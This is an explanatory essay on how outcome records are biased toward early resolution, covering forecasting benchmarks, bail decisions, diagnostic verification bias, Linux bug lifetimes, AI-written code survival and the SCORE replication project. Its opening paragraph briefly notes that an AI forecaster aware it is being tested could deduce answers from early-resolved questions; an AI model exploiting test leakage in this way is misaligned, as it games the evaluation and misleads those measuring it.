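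When a question asks whether something will last, the resolved cases are biased towards no. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve as no on any day but as yes only in 2026. The paper also covers two sets of past questions used to test AI forecasters, in which at least 3.8% and at least 10% of the questions had resolved early in this way. A system that knows it is being tested can deduce the answers to such questions. Both percentages are lower bounds, and they may look small because most of the questions in a set can have short deadlines that have already passed.

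Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which one could check every possible outcome by now. For the 100 questions above, this means waiting until year five or asking a different question at the start. If the forecasters had also given a probability that X would happen within two years, all 100 forecasts could be scored after two years, with 12 yes and 88 no. Keeping every question whose deadline has passed avoids the bias, but it is easy to confuse with keeping every question that has closed, which does not.

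### Bail decisions

Sometimes the person whose judgement is being tested also decides which cases get resolved. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and is supposed to base this on what the defendant would do if released. That can be observed only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) formalised this situation. A "label" is the machine-learning word for a known outcome.

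Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Failure to appear was the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. If judges had released everyone, between about 11% and 38% would have failed to appear, using worst-case bounds.

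The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear, and then asked whether it ranked defendants better than the judges did. A technique called *contraction*, which Lakkaraju and colleagues developed, avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Rank these defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk.
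3. Jail them on paper, riskiest first, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Compare the remaining failures to appear with those the stricter judges actually had.

The comparison is fair only if both groups of judges see similar defendants. In New York, the judge who hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics did not appear to be related to the judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The algorithm would have cut failures to appear by 20.1% by jailing the same number of extra people in order of predicted risk. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more.

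Contraction can only add people to the jail. To find out what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and they used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. On that basis, the algorithm would cut failures to appear by 24.7% at the same release rate. This again assumes that outcomes are missing at random, but judges can see things that are not in the record. If they never released young defendants with visible gang tattoos, for example, the estimates for jailed young people would be too optimistic.

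Hidden information of this kind probably does not explain the result. Most of the estimated gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, so their outcomes are known. The researchers also trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges. If those judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden risk, the model would have predicted too few failures among people released by stricter judges, but its predictions closely matched the actual rates.

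Finally, they made the assumption much harsher by supposing that, at each level of predicted risk, the share of people jailed by the most lenient judges would all have failed to appear. The estimated reduction in failures fell to 58.3% of the original, from 24.7% to about 14%. This assumption is still milder than the full worst case, because it treats people whom only the stricter judges jailed as average for their risk level. But the result makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from the method of filling in the missing outcomes.

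Some defendants have no chance of release under any judge, for example because the law bars bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that reweighting is unreasonable in such cases, because no similar defendants are released, and proposes using the experts' knowledge instead. When several experts consistently reject a kind of case, the method fills in the missing outcome with the one they presumably expected, so it can't reveal a mistake that they all share.

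*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead treats the assignment of judges as an *instrument*, something that changes who gets released without otherwise affecting how defendants behave. Even then, the result may be a range rather than a single figure. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticises several earlier methods for assuming that the recorded facts account for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases in which the decision-maker has unrecorded information, and gives point estimates only under the missing-at-random and overlap assumptions.

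The problem is worse in intensive care. If doctors expect no recovery and stop treatment, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that the outcome is then missing because of the same judgement that a prediction model is supposed to support, and perhaps also because of things doctors notice at the bedside that nobody writes down. The paper concludes that the usual corrections are hard to justify here and can't supply the true outcome for these patients.

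### Medical tests that decide who gets checked

In diagnostic medicine, the result of the test under study often determines which outcomes become known, as a person's decision does in the bail case. For example, a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) screens for prostate cancer, and a biopsy shows whether the cancer is there. But doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they rarely learn about cancers that the blood test missed, a problem called *verification bias*.

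Suppose 1,000 men take such a test and 100 test positive. All 100 have a biopsy, and 40 have cancer. Of the 900 who test negative, 90 have a biopsy anyway, and 9 have cancer.

| | Sensitivity: share of cancers that the test detects | Specificity: share of healthy men who test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a biopsy only | 40/49 = 82% | 81/141 = 57% |
| After correction | 40/130 = 31% | 810/870 = 93% |

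The second row uses Begg and Greenes's correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the method uses the proportions of verified patients with and without the disease to estimate the numbers among unverified patients. Here 10% of the verified negatives have cancer, so the method expects 90 cancers among all 900 negatives. This is the same as giving each verified negative a weight of 10, so it also assumes that men with a negative test who had a biopsy are like those who did not. If doctors ordered the 90 biopsies because those men had symptoms, 90 cancers is probably too many.

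The uncorrected figures overstate sensitivity and understate specificity, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes for studies that verify only positive results. The paper also describes a large study of a lung scan for blood clots, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers accepted the absence of later signs of a clot, a weaker check. Using different checks for different patients can also introduce bias.

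Verification bias used to be common, and may still be. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites Greenes and Begg's review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and a third review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

The correction is fragile if biopsies find very few cancers among the men who tested negative. If the 90 biopsies had found two cancers instead of nine, the corrected sensitivity would be 40/60, or 67%. One cancer would make it 80% and none would make it 100%, so a single patient can change the estimate by 13 to 20 points. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* finds the same problem with corrections of this kind when there are few false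 negatives. Biopsying more of the men who test negative would make the estimate steadier, and choosing them at random would remove the need to assume that they are typical.

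## Software defects that surface years later

Lists of fixed bugs are right-truncated, but software records are otherwise unusually good. Most projects keep their code in git, which stores every change, called a *commit*, with its date and author. Researchers can use these records years later to work out how long each bug on the list lasted.

### Dating a bug

The delay runs from the commit that introduced the bug to the commit that fixed it. The fix is fairly easy to find, because its author often mentions the number of the bug report. The commit that introduced the bug is harder to find. Linux kernel developers often name it in a line of the fix that begins with "Fixes:". Elsewhere, researchers use *git blame*, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

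Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tested the git blame method on 1,171 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker might exploit) whose origin was already known. An earlier study had run the command on every line that a fix changed or deleted and picked the most recent commit it returned, which made the average lifetime 347 days too short. Alexopoulos and colleagues instead average the dates of all the commits returned, giving more weight to those that account for more lines. If three lines lead back to 2016 and one to 2012, the estimate is 2015.

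The average was now 117 days too long. But the errors for single vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the method is useful only for averages. By the study's calculation, the margin of error is about 395 days for a group of 20 vulnerabilities and 176 days for a group of 100.

The delay also depends on whether it ends when the developers learn of a flaw or when the public does. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, studied 20,951 vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue. For 15.4% of them, at least a year passed between the first trace on the development site GitHub and public disclosure. In a sample of 94 of these slow cases, the median time was 9 days to a patch and 619 days to disclosure, so the developers typically knew about the flaw long before the public did.

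### Vulnerabilities in eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They could link 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 listed vulnerabilities to a fix and estimate a lifetime for 5,436.

| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the code behind the Chrome browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
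| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (a tool for inspecting network traffic) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

An exponential curve fits the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days. If the lifetimes are exponential, the chance that somebody finds a vulnerability next month does not depend on how long it has been in the code. The data include only fixed bugs, so they can describe G but not π.

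The average lifetime of vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues suspect that developers add vulnerabilities at least as fast as they remove them, while the code gets older. They think it less likely that developers are introducing fewer vulnerabilities and working through the old ones, because lifetimes stayed exponentially distributed as the mean grew. For Linux, part of the rise may also come from the kernel's git history, which begins in April 2005. A fix from 2011 can therefore show a lifetime of at most about six years, while a fix from 2020 can show fifteen.

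### The kernel's "Fixes:" lines

Qu's analysis, published on the website of the venture fund Pebblebed, covers ordinary kernel bugs as well as vulnerabilities. In January 2026 Qu collected every "Fixes:" line in the kernel's git history, which gave 125,183 pairs, each linking a fix to the commit that introduced the bug. The median bug lasted 0.7 years, and 13.5% lasted more than five years.

Qu's mean of 2.1 years is much shorter than the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for the kernel, but both figures can be right. Only 158 of Qu's records have a CVE number. Most of the rest are presumably ordinary bugs, many of which testers catch before a release. Qu's record is also incomplete, because only 28% of the roughly 448,000 kernel commits that mention "fix" in some form have a proper "Fixes:" line. Some of the others may not fix a bug, but Qu suspects that the tagged commits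 are more likely to fix serious bugs.

Qu first looked only at fixes from 2025, which covered 9,876 bugs with a mean lifetime of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0. Qu considers this sample biased, because it includes very old bugs that were finally found, and prefers the full history. But the full history is biased toward short lifetimes. Suppose developers introduce 100 bugs every year, and people find half of them at once and half after exactly ten years, so the true mean is 5 years. After 20 years, a record that starts with the bugs of year 1 will contain 1,000 quick bugs and 500 slow ones, with a mean of 3.3 years. The fixes from year 20 alone include 50 of each, and their mean is the correct 5 years.

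The real kernel is less steady than this. The 2025 fixes contain too many young bugs if developers introduce more bugs every year, and too many old ones if a new tool clears out old bugs. Neither average is a clean estimate, but 2.8 years is not obviously the worse one.

Some lifetimes are also too short because the bugs are older than the record. The longest in Qu's data is 20.7 years, the full length of the git history, so that bug may well be older. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) gave a range of lifetimes for faults already present in Linux 2.6.0, the start of the period it covered. It made three estimates, assuming that these faults dated from that release, from Linux 1.0, or from January 1999, about halfway between the two.

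### Whether people find bugs faster than before

Qu also grouped the bugs by the year in which they entered the code.

| Year introduced | Bugs found by January 2026 | Share found within a year | Number found within a year (calculated) | Age of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 0% | 0 | 15–16 years |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 31% | about 1,240 | 11–12 years |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 54% | about 6,120 | 7–8 years |
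| 2022 | 11,090 | 69% | about 7,650 | 3–4 years |

Bugs from 2022 can't yet have ten-year lifetimes, so Qu compares the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. Qu calls this "real progress", but that reading has two problems.

The first figure is an artefact of the "Fixes:" line, which hardly existed in 2010. Brown (2014), in *[PATCH] doc* posted a change to the kernel's instructions for contributors in February 2014 that describes the tag as new, and the July version in Slaby (2014), in *[PATCH 3.12 055/170] Documentation/SubmittingPatches* still describes it that way. Anyone who fixed a 2010 bug within a year did so by the end of 2011, more than two years before Brown's change, so the list includes only the slow fixes. This also explains much of the 9.9-year average lifetime that Qu gives for the 2010 bugs. The 31% for 2014 is suspect too, because the tag was still new and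 many developers probably didn't use it yet.

The other problem is that the denominator contains only bugs already found. The 2022 bugs that would be found within a year have all been found, but people will keep finding slower ones for a long time, and each will lower the 69%. Another 3,080 bugs from 2022 would lower the share to 54%, the same as for 2018. Some will surely turn up, since 13.5% of the bugs in the full list took more than five years to find and no 2022 bug is that old.

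The number of bugs found within a year is already final, so it does not have this problem. It rose by 25% from 2018 to 2022. People may have found bugs faster, but developers may also have introduced more bugs or tagged more of their fixes. Tagging habits still vary. Carpenter, in *[PATCH v5] checkpatch*, proposes an automatic reminder for developers who may have left the tag out, and says that the rules on what counts as a fix differ between parts of the kernel.

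A fairer test would take only the bugs found within three years of their introduction, for both 2018 and 2022, and compare the shares found in the first year. This would remove the truncation, though it would still leave out bugs that nobody has found. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) may have the same problem. It covers security fixes that proved incomplete, and concludes that people now detect such failures sooner because the time to the second fix has shrunk. But the data can't yet include a failed fix from 2024 that takes four years to discover.

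### How hard people look

One kernel bug in Qu's data lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. It made the kernel lose track of memory, and a developer could reproduce it by running one test in a loop for about 20 minutes. Apparently nobody had run that test long enough to find the bug.

Differences between parts of the kernel fit this explanation. Bugs last an average of 4.2 years in the code for CAN, a network used in cars and industrial machines, but 1.4 years in graphics code. Qu attributes this to thin testing of the CAN code and dedicated automatic testing of the graphics code. Developers fix bugs that users notice even faster. A *regression* is a bug that breaks something that used to work. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (2024) found that developers took less than a month on average to fix the kernel regressions that a tracking tool recorded between 2021 and 2024.

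It is harder to show that more effort shortens the delay. Qu's *Who Writes the Bugs?* identifies 117 prolific fixers whose bugs lasted an average of 1.1 years, but they were chosen partly for having an average at least 20% below the overall one. Bugs fixed by their own authors lasted 0.88 years, against 2.59 for the rest. Authors may know their code best, but they are also more likely to still be working on the project in the first year after writing a bug than in the tenth.

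Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for an effect of *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzers came into wide use around 2016. The researchers expected the average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities to rise for a while, as fuzzers found old bugs, and then to fall. They saw neither a rise nor a fall for memory errors in Linux, the usual targets of fuzzing. One reason may be that new techniques keep reaching code that older ones missed. For example, one researcher reported a batch of bugs in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and a second batch in 2019. Another possible reason is that most bugs that fuzzers find never get a CVE number.

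The kernel bug from 2003 that Nicholas Carlini found with an AI model is another such case, since only the method of searching had changed. If such tools spread, the average age of bugs when they are fixed may well rise for some years, even as the kernel gets safer.

Automatic testing also produces a better record. The kernel's testing system, syzbot, logs a crash when it first happens, so the list includes unfixed bugs. *SoK* (2026) counts 6,946 fixed bugs and 364 open ones, which means developers have fixed 95% of the bugs, leaving aside any reports closed for other reasons. But syzbot's record begins at the crash, and the bug may have been in the code for years by then.

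### Code written by AI systems

Coding agents, AI systems that make whole changes to a project, have contributed to public projects in large numbers only since about 2025. Several studies follow each line of code from the day a project accepts it and record when a later commit changes or deletes it. Lines still untouched when a study ends are censored, meaning that how long they will last is unknown.

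Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They found that people and agents modified agent-written lines at 0.83 times the rate of human-written lines (the *hazard ratio*), so agent-written lines lasted somewhat longer. This ratio gives equal weight to each *pull request*, a set of changes submitted together. When every line counts equally, the difference is not statistically significant.

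The choice between counting lines and counting packages matters because a few packages are enormous. In the study's illustration, one package adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. As a result, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the packages.

Developers also rewrite good code to add features, so a changed line is not necessarily defective. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) therefore sorted later commits by purpose and treated the purposes as competing risks. Across 182 projects over 13 months, they found no clear overall difference in how quickly agent-written and human-written lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). For bug fixes alone, the hazard ratio was 1.49. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7%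 of human-written ones.

A higher rate of bug fixing may mean that code has more bugs or that more effort goes into finding them. Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, so that code may be getting more scrutiny from agents. The result also depends on how commits are classified by purpose. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran the designs of five published studies on one dataset, and Xia and Miller's finding on corrections changed with the classification method. Xia and Miller had checked their own classifier against 100 commits that one of them labelled by hand, and the agreement was very high.

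The same re-analysis covered 88 combinations of measurement choices. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most respects, however the researchers measured it. Code from Devin, an agent that works more independently, was modified earlier than human code in 15 of 22 combinations when every line was treated as independent. After the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, this was true in only 3 combinations, no more than chance would produce.

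In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits, then looked for the new warnings in the latest version of each project. Of 464,900 warnings, 22.7% were still there.

| Time since the warning appeared | Share still there |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
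| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

The share hardly depends on age. Developers may clear most warnings within weeks and ignore the rest for good, which would put π near 0.77, or the older commits may come from projects with different habits. The figures are a poor guide to bugs that users would notice, because almost nine in ten of the warnings concern style and maintainability, and a warning can also vanish when someone deletes the code around it.

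None of these studies can yet show what happens to bugs that take years to fix. Half of the kernel vulnerabilities in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data took more than 3.7 years to fix, but Xia and Miller's whole record covers only 13 months.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

Comparing two lists of bugs from separate searches can give an idea of how many bugs are missing from both, which a single list can't do. The method, *capture–recapture*, comes from biology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how biologists tag some animals, release them and later catch a second sample. If many animals in the second sample have tags, the population is probably small.

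Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs in a program, and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on the first reviewer's list. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, and so presumably finds about half of all bugs. If 15 is half, the total is 30:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bugs the two reviewers found, and m is the number they both found. Together they found 25 different bugs, so about 5 remain. In the notation for one-sided resolution, d, the share of defects found, is 25/30, or 83%. If both had found only 3 of the same bugs, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still to find.

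The formula divides by zero when there is no overlap. Chapman's version, N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives 29.5 in the example. But it returns a number even when there is no evidence to support one. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a review in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12, and gets a total of 12. That would mean none are left, but a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence of how thorough the other one was.

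The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all bugs are equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost never true, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy bugs and a 10% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average each finds 26 bugs, 18 easy and 8 hard, and they have about 17 in common. The estimated total is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. The reviewers have found 35 different bugs, so they would conclude that 5 remain, when 65 do. If the reviewers specialise in different parts of the program, the estimate is too high, because they have few bugs in common even if together they have found nearly all of them.

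More reviewers improve the estimate, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for a suitable one. The code also has to stay the same between searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the method in which a security team finds vulnerabilities and leaves them unfixed to see whether the testers find them again, but warns that the estimate may be of little use if developers are changing the code quickly.

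One can also estimate how likely a user is to run into an undiscovered bug without estimating how many such bugs exist. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of bugs that have turned up exactly once by the total number of encounters with bugs. If 6 of 100 encounters were with bugs seen only once, the chance that the next encounter is with a new bug is about 6%. On average the estimate is slightly too high, which is the safer direction. In a simulation with 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3% against a true value of 27.7%. The test used simulated data because real bug archives record that a bug was reported, but not how many users encountered it. The method also assumes that people find bugs by accident, so it is much less reassuring about attackers, who search for rare ones.

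## Published research claims and their replication

Nobody logs which published research findings have held up the way developers log bugs and fixes. To find out whether a finding holds up, somebody has to test the claim again with independent evidence, which researchers call a *replication*. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began funding SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme in which 865 researchers eventually examined claims from the social and behavioural sciences. They published the main results in *Nature* in April 2026.

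### From 3,900 papers to 164 results

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), reports the replication part of SCORE. They started with a random sample of papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, each claiming a positive result.

| Stage | Papers | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 3,900 | 100% |
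| Eligible for replication | 1,500 | 38.5% |
| Replication started | 198 | 5.1% |
| Replication completed | 164 | 4.2% |

A replication counted as started once a team began drafting its preregistration, a plan for the study and its analysis that the team files before doing the work.

SCORE resolved 4.2% of the papers, but the total share resolved may be higher, since other laboratories may have tested some of the remaining 3,736. The 4.2% is also not an estimate of π, because it depended heavily on how much effort went into each group of papers. In its first phase, SCORE made 600 papers eligible and completed replications for 139 of them, or 23%. In its second phase, it added 900 papers and completed replications for 25, or 3%. The later claims may have been harder to test, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

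The replication results came out between 7 and 17 years after the original papers, though the delays are shorter if measured to when each team finished its replication. Either way, most of the delay came before anyone started the replication. For 66 of the 164 papers, the teams used existing data that the original study had not used, instead of collecting their own.

Without a programme like SCORE, the wait can be much longer. The New York Times (2026) gives the example of Monte Verde in Chile, where archaeologists discovered an ancient camp in 1976 and dated it to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the study. In March 2026 the team concluded that people lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, which the original researchers dispute. The wait can be shorter when replicators pick recent papers, as the group behind Clearer Thinking's *Three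 Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* does. That group had completed its first dozen attempts by May 2026.

### What the replications found

By the most common criterion, a replication succeeds if its result is statistically significant and has the same pattern as the original. A result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. By this criterion, 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and the figure is 49.3% when every paper counts equally. Replications found a significant effect with the opposite pattern for another 9.7% of papers, and no significant effect for the remaining 40% or so.

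The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0.25 means that one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, and 0.10 means 1%.

Some shrinkage in effect size is normal when researchers replicate only positive results. The median original study had a sample of 206. A correlation in a sample that size is significant only if it is at least 0.14, so if the true correlation is 0.10, every significant study overstates it. About 30% of such studies would be significant by luck, and journals would be more likely to publish those. Tyner and colleagues found signs of this selection when they collected every claim they could from 200 papers, significant or not, and estimated that 89.6% were significant.

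The replications were larger, with a median sample of 545. If the original effects had been as large as reported, the typical replication would have had a 99.6% chance of detecting them, and bad luck could explain few of the failures. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people has about a 65% chance of a significant result, so about one in three such replications would fail even though the effect is real.

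### Thirteen criteria and seven verdicts

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for success and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. To see why the criteria give different results, suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people found 0.10, which are the medians in SCORE. The third column gives the verdicts for this example, calculated with standard approximations.

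| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Verdict on the example | Papers that replicated in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two studies pooled give a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | it does not rule out effects that the original study had at least a 33% chance of detecting | Success | 69.3% |
| Prediction interval | its effect is within the range one would expect from the original, given the sampling error in both studies | Success, narrowly | 51.2% |
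| Statistical significance | it is significant, with the same pattern | Success | 49.3% |
| Original's confidence interval | its effect is inside the original's 95% interval (0.12 to 0.37) | Failure | 38.6% |
| Bayes factor | its data are over ten times more probable if there is an effect than if there is none | Failure | 35.5% |
| Replication's confidence interval | the original effect is inside its 95% interval (0.02 to 0.18) | Failure | 28.6% |

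Meta-analysis is lenient because it counts the original study again, and every original study in SCORE was positive. The criteria based on confidence intervals are strict because they require the two effects to be about the same size, so a replication with a much larger effect also fails. These criteria suit someone who needs to know the size of an effect, such as a government working out whether a programme is worth its cost. Significance is closer to what someone needs if they only want to know whether there is an effect.

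The size of the replication also matters, and a smaller sample can make some criteria harder to pass and others easier. If the replication had found 0.10 with only 50 people, the result would no longer be significant. But its confidence interval would run from −0.18 to 0.37, which includes 0.25, so it would now pass the strictest criterion in the table. Because a study can pass that criterion by being imprecise, it is a poor one to use alone.

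Some of the variation also arises because the criteria covered different sets of papers. The researchers could apply the significance criterion to all 164 papers, but no other criterion to all of them, and one to only 108. Even when two criteria applied to the same papers, the median correlation between their results was 0.51. The replicating researchers' own opinions on whether a finding had replicated matched the significance results almost perfectly (0.98), but Tyner and colleagues accept that other judges might use different standards.

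A completed replication can't be scored as 0 or 1 until somebody chooses a criterion for success, and the same forecast could get a good Brier score under one criterion and a bad score under another.

### Which papers the teams could test

SCORE sampled papers at random, then matched them with replication teams based on which papers suited the available researchers, time and money. Psychology rose from 24% of the sample to 35% of the completed replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%.

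| Discipline | Papers sampled | Replications completed | Share completed | Replicated, by significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 766 | 36 | 4.7% | 47.2% |
| Economics | 673 | 24 | 3.6% | 42.5% |
| Education | 445 | 13 | 2.9% | 63.1% |
| Political science | 551 | 15 | 2.7% | 52.0% |
| Psychology | 950 | 58 | 6.1% | 49.0% |
| Sociology | 515 | 18 | 3.5% | 51.1% |

This imbalance hardly affects the overall result, because reweighting the disciplines to their shares of the sample only moves the rate from 49.3% to 49.8%. Differences within a discipline are a more serious worry. Tyner and colleagues call feasibility the main selection effect, and say it is easy to think of reasons why findings from expensive research would replicate more often, less often or equally often. An expensive study may have had a larger sample, for example, but its researchers may also have been under more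 pressure to produce something publishable.

Comparing the two phases gives a rough check on whether the easiest papers to test were much more or less reliable than the rest. Teams completed 23% of the eligible papers in the first phase, with a success rate of 49.5%, and 3% in the second, with a success rate of 48.0%. A large difference in reliability might have produced a bigger gap between these rates. But the second rate comes from only 25 papers and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and neither phase included many papers that were very hard to test. The worst-case bounds on the replication rate for all 3,900 papers are 2% and 98%.

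### Whether a failed replication tests the same claim

Authors whose findings fail to replicate often object that the new study tested something else. Tyner and colleagues agree that no replication is exact. Their example is a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim, and a team that chooses wrongly may get a null result even though the claim is true.

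SCORE tried to reduce this risk in advance. The teams obtained the original materials where they could and preregistered their designs. Independent reviewers checked each design, as did at least one of the original authors if any agreed to take part. Any reviewer who thought a difference mattered could say so before the result was known. Tyner and colleagues say this gives some confidence in the replications, but that a single failure does not prove the original claim wrong. The replication may have differed in a relevant way that people missed, or it may have failed by chance. A success does not prove a claim right either, since both studies may share a flaw, such as a faulty questionnaire.

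The objection is stronger if the critics can name the difference that matters and test it. Without such a test, the objection protects the claim by narrowing it. If an effect appeared only among Americans in 2009, a paper that presented it as a general fact about voters was wrong. The narrow claim may still be true, but nobody can go back to 2009 to check, so its resolved fraction is close to zero.

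Tyner and colleagues reply more broadly that the verdict on any one study matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates and explanations improve. This is a reasonable view of how science progresses, but it doesn't help someone who wants to score a forecast about a particular paper.

### Checks without new data, and retraction

Checking a paper with its own data is often quicker. *Reproduction* repeats the original analysis on the same data, and a *robustness* test tries other reasonable analyses. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary by the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated SCORE, reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers and got the same result at least approximately for 74% of them and precisely for 54%. In the robustness tests, at least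 five analysts independently reanalyzed each of 100 papers. Of their analyses, 74% led to the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

These checks are poor substitutes for replication. Abatayo and colleagues' *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026) reports pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 among replicability, reproducibility and robustness. Education had the highest replication rate of any field (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%). Economics had the lowest replication rate (43%), but 70% of its papers could be reproduced. Sharing data and code makes a calculation easy to repeat, but the finding may still not hold in another sample.

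A journal can also resolve a claim by *retracting* the paper, or formally withdrawing it, but this is rare and can be slow. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It retracted the paper in 2010, long after larger studies had found no such link. Journals generally retract papers for misconduct or serious errors, so an honest study with an unlucky sample will usually stay in print even after a failed replication. Journals have no corresponding notice for papers that turn out to be right. Like a list of fixed bugs, a list of retractions is right-truncated, because it omits papers that will be retracted but haven't been yet.

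### Predicting which claims will replicate

Since replication is slow and expensive, SCORE also tested whether people could predict the results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares two prediction methods on 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on the replication results, and the researchers read the prices as probabilities. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim following a fixed procedure, and the researchers combined their estimates mathematically.

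Mody and colleagues could score these forecasts on only 37 replications, about 1.2% of the papers. The markets classified 73% of them correctly and the groups 68%. Both methods had an AUC of 0.76, which means that given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, they gave the higher forecast to the one that replicated 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the markets' accuracy runs from about 59% to 87%, which is too wide to tell which method is better. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time over 132 replications, which makes it more likely that they had skill.

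Machines did worse at first. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems that SCORE teams built to predict the experts' judgements, which were far more plentiful than replication results. The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science ran a three-round public competition to predict whether published research claims would replicate. The baseline was a Brier score of 0.25, which a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The Center published the results of the third round and a comparison of all three.

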